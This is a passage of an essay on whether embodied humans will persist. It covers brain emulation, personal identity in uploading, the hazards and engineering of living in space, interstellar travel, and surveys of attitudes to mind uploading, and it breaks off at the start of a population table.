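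The largest detailed mouse model is further from being a copy of an individual brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. Researchers built the model from databases of cell types and connections, not from the wiring of any one mouse, so it contains no mouse's memories. It does show that computers can run a detailed model of this size.

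Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would take about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 10^17 operations per second and 1.2 to 2.5 petabytes for a human brain. That much memory would require 4,000 to 9,000 AI chips of the kind sold in 2025, far fewer than the largest data centres hold. Moving data between the chips fast enough would be harder, and the requirements could grow enormously if the behaviour of individual molecules matters.

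Checking the result may be the least developed step. Researchers have trained a neural network on about two hours of video of a zebrafish's brain activity, and it can forecast what about 70,000 neurons will do next, even though it contains no map of how they are connected. Accurate forecasts therefore don't prove that a model works the way the brain does. A more demanding test is to switch particular neurons on or off in both the animal and the model and compare the effects. The field has no agreed standard for this, and Zanichelli and colleagues rated no existing model highly on every aspect of realism.

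Checking a human upload would mean testing its character and decades of memory. If the scan had destroyed the brain, testers would have to rely on records and the judgement of people who had known the person. Small errors in how the model learned might also take years to show. Many worm models cover only a few seconds of behaviour, but an upload would have to stay sane for at least a lifetime.

### Which steps could AI speed up?

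AI has already transformed neuron tracing, and it could probably remove most of the remaining human checking. It could also compress the brain images, fit models to data, design microscopes and run robotic laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large supply of capable artificial researchers could make a big difference.

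Reasoning alone can't tell researchers how a particular receptor changes a synapse, or how connections shift over a year of learning. They need measurements, and many haven't been made. The short companion to the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), calls data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. AI could choose more informative experiments and run thousands of them at once, but an experiment on a year of learning would still take a year. The companion suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. These projects would also show which biological details can be left out, and therefore how hard it would be to emulate a human brain.

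Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave median dates of 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Their median estimates for a human ranged from a 10 percent chance by 2075 to a 90 percent chance by 2200. Schons expects readers of his essay to live to see human emulation, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests it is a few decades away. The survey is from 2024, before AI began to do a large share of research, so its dates may be too late, but the difference hardly matters for the far future. Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever being achievable.

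### What being software would change

In *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argues that people who run on computers would have effects well beyond those of a technology like the internet, mainly because they could be copied, sped up and placed in surroundings that someone chooses.

A lawyer with too much work could make a copy of herself, run it fast until the job was done, and then let it retire at a slower, cheaper speed. Copying would also allow experiments that are impossible now. Someone unsure about a career could have copies try several and report back, and social scientists could learn what makes people happy by comparing copies whose lives differed in one respect. The copies would have to agree, and one given a miserable career might regret it. Employers could add workers for the price of hardware, and the economist Robin Hanson builds his picture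 of an economy of emulations from this possibility.

Differences in speed would separate uploads from embodied people even if both stayed on Earth. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than a brain, a one-minute answer from her embodied brother would seem to her to take nearly 17 hours. She could slow down to talk to him, but each day at his speed would put her more than two years behind colleagues who kept running at full speed.

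Backups would protect uploads from most accidents. If a fire destroyed the computer, the operator could restart the mind elsewhere from its last saved state, and it would lose only its memories since then. Uploads would face other dangers, such as theft, deletion and being run against their will by whoever held a copy.

The designers of a virtual world could abolish hunger, disease and physical violence, but they could also make a regime permanent. Karnofsky worries about "lock-in", in which the people who control a virtual society program it to undo any change they dislike. A ruler of uploads need not grow old and die as human tyrants do, and his subjects couldn't escape the computer without his permission.

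### Would the upload be conscious?

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a woman called Ana, destroying it in the process, and then run a perfect emulation of it. The emulation remembers her childhood, loves her children and is sure that it is Ana. Ana might still not have survived. The emulation might have no experiences, or it might have experiences but be a new person.

David Chalmers defends the possibility of conscious uploads in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), partly with an argument about gradual neuron replacement. If Ana's neurons were replaced one by one with artificial neurons that affected their neighbours exactly as the old ones did, her behaviour would never change, and she would go on describing vivid colours and pains. If she ended up with no experiences, they must have vanished at a single replacement or faded over many. It would be strange if replacing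 one neuron in 86 billion ended her experience. Fading would be strange too, because halfway through, a rational person would be sincerely describing bright red while experiencing a dull pink or hardly anything. Chalmers concludes that her experience most likely stays the same throughout.

The argument assumes that what neurons do to each other is all that matters, or at least that a mind couldn't be so badly wrong about itself. Critics deny this. John Searle pointed out that a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Defenders reply that a computer model of a calculator does calculate. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or calculation. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for doubt. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system influence one another,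 and the circuits of an ordinary computer are arranged quite differently from the brain they model. If the theory is right, an emulation could be unconscious on ordinary chips but conscious on hardware built like a brain.

### Would the upload be the same person?

Chalmers distinguishes several ways of uploading, and intuitions about them conflict. Suppose first that a harmless scanner copies Ana while she sits in a chair. She gets up and goes home, and most people would say that the upload is somebody else, however similar. If the technicians then killed Ana, her death wouldn't seem to turn the upload into her. A destructive scan has the same result, except that she dies a little earlier. So Ana doesn't seem to survive a destructive scan either.

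Gradual replacement leads to the opposite conclusion. If surgeons replaced 1 percent of Ana's brain each month with electronics that do the same job, she would surely still be there after the first month. No later month looks more dangerous than the first, so she should survive all hundred.

Both arguments have weak points. Some philosophers reply to the first that a person can continue as her closest successor, so the upload is Ana if nobody else has a better claim. Her survival would then depend on whether a body in another room is still alive, which many find absurd. A critic of the second can answer that small steps add up, just as removing single grains eventually leaves no heap of sand, even though no one removal seems to destroy it. It is also unclear whether Ana, if she survives a hundred monthly steps, would survive a hundred in an hour or in a second. At some speed the operation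 becomes hard to tell apart from a destructive scan, and there is no obvious point at which survival turns into death.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and much less sure about destructive uploading. But gradual uploading is further from being possible. All the leading plans for mapping a whole brain at synaptic resolution involve preserving and destroying it. Gradual replacement would need billions of tiny devices that could learn what each neuron does inside a living brain and then take over from it without error.

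Whether the person survives in these cases depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, it is the continuity of memories, character and intentions. On the biological view, which Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997), each of us is a living organism, so a computer program could not be the same individual as any of us.

| Procedure | Psychological view | Biological view |
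|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | Ana survives, if there is only one upload and a computer can carry on her mental life | Ana dies |
| Gradual replacement | Ana survives | Ana may survive while her body lives, but is left behind if the mind moves to another machine |
| Copy while the original lives | Ana stays in her body and the upload is usually counted as someone new | Ana stays in her body |

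The psychological view explains why people care so much about dementia, which can destroy a personality while the body stays healthy. Copying is a problem for this view. Two uploads made from the same scan would be equally continuous with Ana, but they can't both be her, since they are two people. The biological view can easily account for copies, but brain transplants are harder. If surgeons moved Ana's cerebrum, with all her memories, into another body, this view seems to imply that she would stay behind in the body it was taken from.

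Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters, using imagined cases in which one person divides into two. In one case, surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and either half alone would be enough to carry on his memories and character. If only one transplant worked, he would survive. If both worked, he couldn't be identical to both of the people who woke up. Parfit argued that this double success couldn't be as bad as death, because his relation to each person would be the same as if the other transplant had failed. He concluded that psychological continuity is what matters, and that any cause of it would do, including a machine.

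If Parfit is right, Ana doesn't need to know whether the upload is "really" her. Someone conscious will remember her life and carry out her plans, and that is about as good as surviving. Many people can't accept this. When Ana dreads an operation, she wants to know whether she will feel the pain, and being told that someone very like her will feel it doesn't seem to answer her question. Others object that bizarre cases in which one person divides into two shouldn't overturn our view of what matters in ordinary life, where identity and psychological continuity almost always go together. Ana also can't take comfort in Parfit's conclusion if uploads aren't conscious.

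In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, 54 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27 percent towards survival. This is surprising, because respondents favoured the psychological view of identity over the biological one by 44 percent to 19 percent. Doubts about machine consciousness may be part of the reason. The split was much closer when the survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40 percent choosing death and 35 percent survival. Philosophers seem to worry more about the change from flesh to software than about the loss of the original atoms.

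### Extinction by consent

If everyone chose a destructive upload and no more children were born, humans could voluntarily end their own species while believing that they were extending their lives. This would happen if uploads were conscious but weren't the same people as the originals. Every human being would have died and been replaced by a new person with their memories. Humanity might still have successors, whose lives could be very good. It would also happen if uploads weren't conscious, but then nobody would be left, only machines producing descriptions of happy lives.

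People couldn't discover the mistake by asking the uploads. A good emulation of Ana will report that she woke up feeling fine whether or not Ana survived and whether or not the emulation feels anything, because that is what Ana would say. Yet such reports would be very persuasive, and a society could gradually stop doubting that people survive uploading without having settled the question. Someone who had spoken to her uploaded parents every week for ten years would probably stop worrying about whether they had survived, although those conversations had given her no new evidence that they had.

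How much a person risks by uploading depends on how long she could otherwise live. A dying woman with no other treatment loses little by having a destructive scan, even if she thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of saving her. A healthy 30-year-old could lose decades, or centuries if medicine can keep her young. Cautious people would therefore live in their bodies for as long as they could and upload at the end. If Earth kept a steady population of 10 billion, with an average life of 80 years, about 125 million people would reach that point each year. After 8,000 years, a trillion people would have uploaded, and 10 billion would still be living in bodies on Earth.

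If scanning were harmless, the original person could go on living in their body. Uploading would end embodied human life on Earth only if almost everyone gave up their bodies and those who refused left no descendants.

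## Can human bodies live permanently beyond Earth?

Human bodies could probably live permanently beyond Earth if engineers supplied nearly everything that Earth now provides, including its gravity. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but they were healthy adults who relied on deliveries from Earth and usually went home after about six months. A permanent settlement would also have to raise children and replace its own machines. Nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy in the weak gravity of the Moon or Mars.

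### Radiation

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field stop most cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei travelling at close to the speed of light. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) collects measurements from places without that protection. A detector aboard the Curiosity rover recorded 1.84 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and about 0.64 on the surface. The surface rate is about 230 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundred times the natural dose on Earth. A round trip with 500 days on Mars would deliver nearly 1 sievert, which by the usual rule of thumb raises a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points. The rule comes mostly from studies of other kinds of radiation, so it may not fit cosmic rays well.

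A thin shield can make things worse. Cosmic rays break up atoms in the shield and produce showers of new particles, so 28 grams of cover per square centimetre raises the yearly dose on Mars to 295 millisieverts in the model that Turyshev uses. Thirty times as much cover, about 3 metres of solid rock or 5.6 metres of loose soil, cuts it to 2.9. Settlers who lived under that much cover could spend about 45 minutes a day outdoors and stay within 10 millisieverts a year. (Turyshev chose that limit for the design. Nobody has shown that it is safe for children.)

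Radiation from solar storms is more intense but easier to block. During the storm of August 1972, a layer of soil weighing 20 grams per square centimetre would have cut the dose to the bone marrow of an astronaut on the Moon by about 97 percent.

### Weak gravity

Doctors know most about the effects of weightlessness. Nine of 17 astronauts in one group still hadn't regained all the bone density in their shins a year after landing. In a group of 11, the eyeballs had shortened slightly after about six months in orbit, and much of the change remained a year later. In another group of 11, blood in a large neck vein stagnated or ran backwards in six people, and one person had a clot.

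Settlers on the Moon or Mars would live in partial gravity rather than weightlessness. The evidence on the effects of partial gravity comes mostly from mice in centrifuges on the space station. At two thirds of Earth's gravity, their muscles stayed normal on the measures that researchers tested. At one third, slightly below Mars's 0.38, their muscles were only partly protected. After less than four weeks at the Moon's gravity, one sixth of Earth's, mice had about 30 percent less spongy bone near the knee than mice on the ground. Mice load their bones differently from people, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the losses would level off.

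### Pregnancy and childhood

No woman has been pregnant or given birth in space. Mouse embryos have developed there for four days, from two cells to the stage just before they implant in the womb. Freeze-dried mouse sperm that spent almost six years on the space station produced pups after fertilisation on Earth. Rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit. But no mammal has completed a whole life cycle off Earth.

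In one worrying result, female mice that spent 42 days in space could still conceive after returning, but their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups over nine months, and their granddaughters had smaller egg reserves. Turyshev wants other researchers to repeat the work, because the stress of launch and landing could have caused these effects instead of weightlessness or radiation.

Even if children born on Mars were healthy, it would take a long time to establish that having children there is safe. If none of 300 babies had a particular disorder, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and their parents would have had to take the risk without knowing how large it was. Animal experiments should come first, but mice mature in weeks, so experiments on them would reveal little about a human skeleton that takes 18 years to grow.

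Small settlements also risk inbreeding. Keeping it below 5 percent for 40 generations, or about a thousand years, requires about 390 people to have children in each generation. In practice the number is higher, because some people are related and some have larger families than others. Frozen sperm and eggs could supply much of the needed genetic variety without extra passengers.

### Air, water, food and spare parts

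Equipment on the space station recovers about 98 percent of the water it collects. Wordsworth points out in *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human* that each astronaut still needs over a tonne of supplies from Earth every year, while most solid waste burns up in departing cargo ships. A settlement would have to turn that waste back into food.

The most ambitious attempt to keep people alive in a sealed ecosystem was Biosphere 2, a complex of just over 3 acres in Arizona with its own rainforest, wetland and coral reef. Eight people went in for two years in 1991. They quarrelled, carbon dioxide levels swung widely, and soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. Bare concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the microbes gave off, which hid the problem for a while. After 16 months the air contained only about 14 percent oxygen, compared with 21 percent outside, and the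 managers had to pump more in.

Later trials have been smaller and more tightly controlled. In 2017 and 2018, two teams of students at Beihang University in Beijing took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory, for a total of 370 days. The project reported recycling about 98 percent of its material. That was much better than Biosphere 2, but the laboratory drew its electricity from outside, and a year is too short to reveal problems that develop slowly.

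In Turyshev's example of a slow failure, 1 milligram of a contaminant leaks each day into 10 cubic metres of perfectly recycled water. Its concentration reaches 10 micrograms a litre in 100 days and keeps rising until something removes it. Other failures are fast. If the scrubbers broke down in a habitat where 1,000 people shared 100,000 cubic metres of air, carbon dioxide would rise to about ten times its normal level in 16 hours.

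Machines wear out too. Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people, growing by 1 percent a year, would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident every year. Making it all locally would raise electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 kilowatts per person. That is about eight times the energy an average person on Earth uses from all sources. Silicon chips would be especially hard to make. Wordsworth notes that the quartz sand used for them is common on Earth because of water and plate tectonics, but very rare elsewhere in the Solar System.

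Medicines are another weak point. Good launch opportunities for Mars come every 26 months, so one missed delivery leaves 52 months between shipments. Of 91 medicines on the space station with a recorded shelf life, 54 last 36 months at most. Until a settlement can make such supplies itself, it would not survive long after the factories on Earth stopped producing them.

### The Moon, Mars or a rotating habitat

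| | Moon | Mars | Rotating habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.17 of Earth's | 0.38 of Earth's | Whatever the builders choose |
| Air outside | Almost none | About 0.6% of Earth's pressure | None |
| Sunlight | Strong, but nights last two weeks at most sites | 43% of Earth's, before dust | Continuous, and as strong as at Earth if the habitat orbits nearby |
| Local material | Rock and soil, with some ice near the poles | Water, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, rock | None, so builders bring it from asteroids or the Moon |
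| One-way signal to Earth | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes | Depends on the orbit |

A habitat can simulate gravity by spinning. To give people on the rim an acceleration a while turning at ω radians per second, it needs a radius of r = a/ω². Full Earth gravity requires a radius of 224 metres at two turns a minute, or 56 metres at four. Spinning faster saves material but makes people dizzy when they turn their heads. Four aviators spent 12 days in a room turning ten times a minute, but nobody has spent years living in a rotating room.

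The first tests could use two 100-tonne modules circling each other at the ends of a cable about 450 metres long. Turyshev estimates that the cable would weigh under 2 tonnes, excluding joints and safety margins. A closed cylinder of the same radius, 500 metres long, would provide 70 hectares of ground, but its curved wall alone would need about 670,000 tonnes of steel, roughly the mass of a solid metal asteroid 55 metres across.

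*Terraforming the dwarf planet* (2020) shows why many proponents of settling space would rather build habitats in space than land on a planet. It proposes attaching spinning habitats to a disk-shaped frame in a high orbit around Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. Each resident would have 2,000 square metres, including fields and forests. The habitats would have Earth's gravity, Earthlike air and radiation shielding, and as much sunlight as southern Germany, but no storms or earthquakes. Builders could keep adding habitats until the living area exceeded Earth's.

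People on Mars would need a centrifuge to live under Earth-level gravity, and giving the planet thick air would be slow. Adding a trillion kilograms of gas a year would take about 3,900 years to raise the pressure by a thousandth of Earth's. A much larger industry could work faster, but Mars's gravity would still be 38% of Earth's.

Planets do have one clear advantage, which is the material already on site. Martian settlers can pile up local soil for shielding, whereas builders of a space habitat must haul in every tonne. I still think the habitat is the better bet for raising children, because industry can supply the extra material.

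### Crewed plans at the end of 2026

No government or company is close to building either kind of settlement. News.at's *NASA hält an Mond-Plänen fest* (2026) reports that four astronauts flew around the Moon in April, the first people to go near it in more than 50 years, and that China aims to land people there by 2030. NASA (2026) plans to practise docking with two new lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts in 2028. It wants a base that people could occupy permanently from about the early 2030s. These dates could easily slip. CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* (2026) reports that, as of October, neither lander had carried a crew and Blue Origin's had never flown.

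Mars is further off. In November, SpaceX recovered the upper stage of its Starship rocket from orbit for the first time. Launches could become much cheaper if the company can reuse it reliably. But VietNamNet's *SpaceX sẽ làm gì tiếp theo sau kỳ tích Starship vừa lập?* (2026) describes crewed flights to Mars as a long-term ambition without a firm schedule. Turyshev estimates, with low confidence, that the first will happen between 2036 and 2046, and declines to estimate when a population could survive without Earth.

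### Should people wait, or send robots?

In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that space enthusiasts greatly overestimate how much anyone knows about having children in space, keeping a sealed ecosystem alive, and governing a settlement under existing law. They would rather do the research first than start with a small settlement now. In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue that robots can explore space more cheaply than people and without risking lives.

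The astronomer Milan Ćirković criticises both camps in *The nutshell kings* (2022). He argues that sceptics mistake objections to Mars for objections to settling space, since even if Mars is hopeless, people could live in artificial habitats or hollowed-out asteroids. He is right about gravity, because Mars's low gravity rules out some plans for settling there but not habitats. But a habitat needs a closed ecosystem, spare parts and medicine as much as a Mars settlement does, and requires more construction before anyone can move in, so much of the Weinersmiths' case still holds.

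Ćirković also compares waiting to putting off action on climate change, and asks when the wait is supposed to end. It could reasonably end once several generations of mammals have bred normally under the planned conditions and a sealed ecosystem has run for years without outside help. Waiting that long seems to give up only a modest amount of protection against extinction. Turyshev gives an example in which Earth has a 1 percent chance of losing its whole population within a century, and a settlement would survive the disaster nine times out of ten. A settlement that is ready at once cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.9 percentage points, while one that takes 30 years to become independent cuts it by 0.63 points.

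In a later essay, *We the Living* (2026), Ćirković complains that critics ask whom a refuge in space would save before they ask whether it would work. The complaint is fair, but a settlement that depends on imported chips and medicines doesn't work as a refuge.

On robots, he replies that a machine able to do all the research on Mars could also bring up children and compose operas on Earth, which he considers absurd. This seems more like a forecast now that AI systems can do original research in mathematics. A better reply to Goldsmith and Rees is that people can want to live in space for reasons other than exploring it, just as people live in Spain for reasons other than studying it. Those reasons would remain even if machines did all the exploring and astronauts lost their jobs.

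Wordsworth hopes to extend the whole biosphere into space, rather than send only robots or people sealed inside machinery. He would start with enclosed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or icy asteroids. His main practical argument is that bacteria constantly take in raw materials to grow and repair themselves, and no machine in space has yet done this. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) similarly examines whether organisms without minds could grow the walls that keep their surroundings habitable. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) objects that Wordsworth passes over the biological difficulties, and that machines could copy themselves if somebody supplied the most complex parts. The objection is reasonable, and transformative AI might make even those parts on site.

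### What cheap robots would and wouldn't solve

If robots could build more robots from asteroids or soil, and AI could design whatever physics allows, most of the engineering problems could be solved with enough time and energy. Turyshev estimates that burying the living space of 1,000 Martian settlers would take 157,000 tonnes of soil, or 4.3 years at 100 tonnes a day. A robot fleet that doubled every year could move a thousand times as much per day after a decade. The same machines could build power plants, chip factories and drug laboratories, and keep enough spares for the settlement to survive almost any breakdown. An AI doctor on site wouldn't have to wait for advice from Earth.

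Robots can't show whether a child would develop normally in Mars's gravity, which is 0.38 of Earth's. Testing this directly would take as long as a child takes to grow up. Superhuman researchers could choose better experiments and run many in parallel, and they might eventually predict development from the behaviour of cells. They might also find drugs or genetic changes that adapt the body to Mars, but children adapted this way might be unable to live comfortably on Earth.

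A rotating space habitat with Earth-level gravity, thick shielding and ordinary air would avoid most of this uncertainty. Only a few biological questions would remain open, such as the effects of lifelong rotation and of living with a limited set of microbes. Cheap labour therefore helps habitats more than settlements on planets, because it makes the huge amount of construction habitats need a minor drawback but does not change the gravity of Mars.

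### Getting to other stars

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, would need about 75,000 years to travel that far, while a ship moving at 5 percent of the speed of light would need 85 years.

Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimates that carrying a living person requires around 100 tonnes, most of it habitat and life support. A ship for 1,000 people would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Accelerating it to 5 percent of light speed would take about 10^22 joules, or 18 years of the world's present energy use, even with perfect engines and without counting the energy needed to slow down on arrival. The passengers would live in a closed settlement that could not receive supplies for generations, and many who arrived would never have seen Earth.

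Sending frozen cells instead of people would avoid most of that. Hein mentions proposals for an AI to raise people at the destination from stored human cells, so that nobody has to live through the voyage. The cells would need good shielding, because they can't repair themselves while frozen, and at the dose rate on the way to Mars an 85-year trip adds up to about 57 sieverts. But a freezer is much easier to shield than a town. The machines would then need artificial wombs that work from conception to birth, and would have to bring up the first generation without human adults. Even if they could do this very well, whether anyone should start a child's life that way is a hard question.

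A ship that carries only computers is simpler. Hein estimates that a probe able to match one human brain could weigh about 260 tonnes by mid-century, which is less than the allowance for three living passengers. Computers would make up 40 tonnes, solar panels 100, radiators to get rid of heat 100, and everything else 20. The estimate assumes that computers will do about 100,000 times as much computation per kilogram by 2050, which may be too optimistic. But Hein also allows 10^20 operations a second for one brain. If 10^17 is enough, as simple models of neurons suggest, the same probe could run a thousand uploads at once.

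Uploads have other advantages on a long trip. The crew can switch themselves off until they arrive, and each extra crew member adds only the weight of the data storage. Once the probe has built a receiver, later travellers can follow by radio at the speed of light. For these reasons, AI systems and uploads would probably go first and farthest. Centauri Dreams also expects machines to go first, and hopes that people will follow with their help. That seems possible, since machines that can build factories around another star could also build a habitat there and raise people in it. But embodied humans would then live only where machines had prepared a place for them.

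Whether humans settle space in living bodies may depend on how far they go. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, Ćirković distinguishes between settling the Solar System, where messages take minutes or hours; nearby stars, where they take years or decades; and the wider galaxy and beyond, where they take thousands to millions of years. Living people could settle the Solar System, and perhaps the nearest stars if medicine lengthens their lives. Over longer distances, there seems to be little reason to send living bodies when sending data would be enough.

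### Where an off-Earth economy would form

Being able to live in space doesn't give most people a reason to move there. In *We Colonize The Sun First*, Hanson (2020) argues that for centuries businesses have gained a great deal from being close to one another, while only a few percent of income has gone to energy and raw materials. A business that left Earth would give up the benefits of proximity for cheaper energy and materials, which would save it little. Supporting human bodies in space is also expensive. Hanson expects the economy beyond Earth to stay a small fraction of the total as long as these conditions hold.

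Hanson thinks two changes will push economic growth beyond Earth. First, emulations or other human-level robots will take over most work, and they can live in space much more easily than humans can. Later, growth will use up what Earth can provide. Materials can be recycled but energy can't, so he expects energy and cooling to run short first. At recent growth rates, he thinks this is at least several centuries away. If industry doubled every year, waste heat would force growth off Earth in about a decade.

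The Sun is the obvious source of more energy. Hanson expects robots to crowd together close to it, just far enough out for their materials to stay solid, and to bring in what they need from Mercury. They would still benefit from being near each other, so once some had moved, others would follow. In science fiction, people usually move outwards, to Mars and the moons of the giant planets, but sunlight is weaker there. At Jupiter it is only about a twenty-seventh as strong as at Earth.

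Hanson acknowledges the objection that fusion fuel may be easier to collect from the giant planets than from the Sun. Industry can stay where it is if the fuel is cheap to ship, but otherwise the economy might move outwards first. He also leaves open how strongly the benefits of closeness will keep activity near Earth after better sites become available.

That last uncertainty matters most to people who stay in their bodies on Earth. The longer industry stays on the ground, the more its waste heat will affect them, though a swarm of solar collectors close to the Sun could dim their daylight.

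## Would people choose to keep their bodies and stay on Earth?

Many people would choose to keep their bodies and stay on Earth, at least at first. People surveyed about mind uploading are divided, and staying as they are requires no decision. Over thousands of years, though, the opinions of people alive in 2026 matter less than how many children are born to people who stay, how many of those children also stay, and whether anyone who gives up a body can get one back.

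### What people think now

For *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults online in February 2024. They asked how strongly people supported or opposed "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system". On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the average was 1.72, slightly below the midpoint. The answers were about as spread out as if equal numbers had picked each of the five options. Men, younger people and those who follow science news were more supportive, while religion and political ideology made no clear difference.

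The same people were slightly more in favor of transforming other planets so that humans can live there, with an average of 2.28. But someone can want Mars developed without wanting to move there. Even Antarctica, which has breathable air and normal gravity, has no permanent residents.

Other researchers have studied whether people find uploading morally acceptable. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Everyone read a story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one's function to a computer. When they finish, his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal."

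In one of the Finnish experiments, the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and people judged him no significantly differently for it. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* reports that these participants generally disapproved whatever the destination. In another experiment, whether his heart stopped or kept beating also made no difference.

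Science fiction fans were more approving, while people who care a lot about moral purity or are easily disgusted by sexual matters were less approving. But in the largest of the four studies, these three traits together explained only 9 percent of the variation in people's answers, so they poorly predict who would refuse.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) used a similar story with 1,007 native English speakers, who rated their approval from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who believe the mind ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. The overall average works out to about 4.2, just above the midpoint. About two thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, a far larger share than in the world population, so a worldwide average would probably be lower.

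Even living much longer in one's own body has mixed appeal. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no and 38 percent said yes, although 68 percent thought most other people would want the treatments.

### How much these answers can predict

Participants in the uploading studies judged a fictional scientist or a research programme. They did not have to decide whether to be uploaded themselves, and a person can approve of somebody else's choice without wanting to make it. In the story, the scientist wakes up in the computer and is still himself, which removes the main doubt about uploading. A real patient would have to decide without knowing whether uploading preserves the person.

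Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that most people see uploading as a way to live longer rather than a way to die, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, but the link was no longer statistically significant in the final analysis. The paper also reports that people who condemn suicide were more approving. That result may be backwards, because people with high scores on the suicide scale approved of uploading more, and the paper describes a high score as accepting suicide.

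Opinions about a technology can change quickly once it works. In vitro fertilisation met strong moral objections before the first IVF birth in 1978, and parents have since had more than ten million children with its help. Science fiction readers may be more likely to approve of uploading because they are familiar with it, in which case support will grow as the idea spreads, or people who already like such ideas may simply read more science fiction. It is also unclear whether the higher support among young people will last, because they may become more cautious as they get older.

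Based on the surveys, it is fairly safe to predict that if uploading became available soon, some people would want it and a great many would refuse. We can't infer from the surveys whether the refusers' descendants would still refuse 300 generations later.

### Majorities, rights and convenience

The political case for embodied life starts with those refusers. Under any government that is even roughly democratic and respects human rights, a large share of people, probably most, will want to live on Earth in their bodies. Many will want children, and many of those children will also want to live this way. To end embodied life, a government would have to forcibly upload people like the Amish or alter their minds until they agreed. No electorate is likely to vote for that, and in a decent democracy a bare majority wouldn't be enough.

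Selection is another reason to expect people to keep their bodies. People who upload stop having biological children, so each new generation on Earth comes from parents who kept their bodies long enough to raise a family. If children tend to share their parents' preference for embodied life, the groups most committed to it will make up a growing share of those who remain.

The reply is that practical advantages have often overcome strong objections. Some people once refused to be photographed for fear of losing part of their soul. Many societies forbade women to work outside the home, and many condemned lending at interest, which the world economy now depends on. No culture has lasted 10,000 years. A traditional attachment to biological bodies might come to seem as outdated as the fear of being photographed, given that uploads would have backups, speed and easy travel.

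History supports this reply only in part. Most of these objections lost majority support, but few disappeared. Some Muslims still refuse to pay or charge interest, and most Amish still do without mains electricity. Embodied life could also continue without any one culture lasting 10,000 years, as long as there were always enough people somewhere who wanted bodies and children. The Amish have existed for little more than 300 years, and if they vanished, another group could take their place.

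The political case also has a gap, because democracy protects people from being forced to upload but doesn't stop them from choosing to. If uploading is legal, people could upload one at a time, each for private reasons, and a majority that would have been horrified by the final result might never get to vote on it. And if uploads can vote and copy themselves, embodied people could become a small minority of the electorate within a few years. They would then have to rely on their rights for protection, because they would no longer have the numbers to win a vote.

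Anders Sandberg takes a middle position in an essay in The Conversation. He imagines Amish-like groups that would refuse enhancement and uploading on principle, even if both were as cheap and common as mobile phones. Automation they never see might protect their villages. If biological humans survive the dangers of the present but later die out, he thinks the most likely reason is a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and post-human species.

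Sandberg's position seems the most plausible of the three for the first few centuries. Whether it holds for much longer depends partly on arithmetic. The two models below are not forecasts, and use round numbers to illustrate which factors matter.

### If people still have children and die

Suppose that people live ordinary lifespans. From one generation to the next, a community changes as follows:

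next generation = this generation × (children per couple ÷ 2) × share of children who stay.

A community that has six children per couple and keeps 85 percent of them, roughly like the Amish today, grows by a factor of 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 each generation. One that has 1.6 children per couple shrinks even if it keeps 95 percent of them. Its size changes by a factor of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 each generation, so after ten generations only about 6 percent of it is left. If every child stayed, it would still be down to 11 percent.

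Suppose both communities share a world of 8 billion people, with 99.9 percent in the small-family community and 0.1 percent in the large-family one, and that everyone who leaves either community uploads.

| Generation | Small families | Large families | Total with bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
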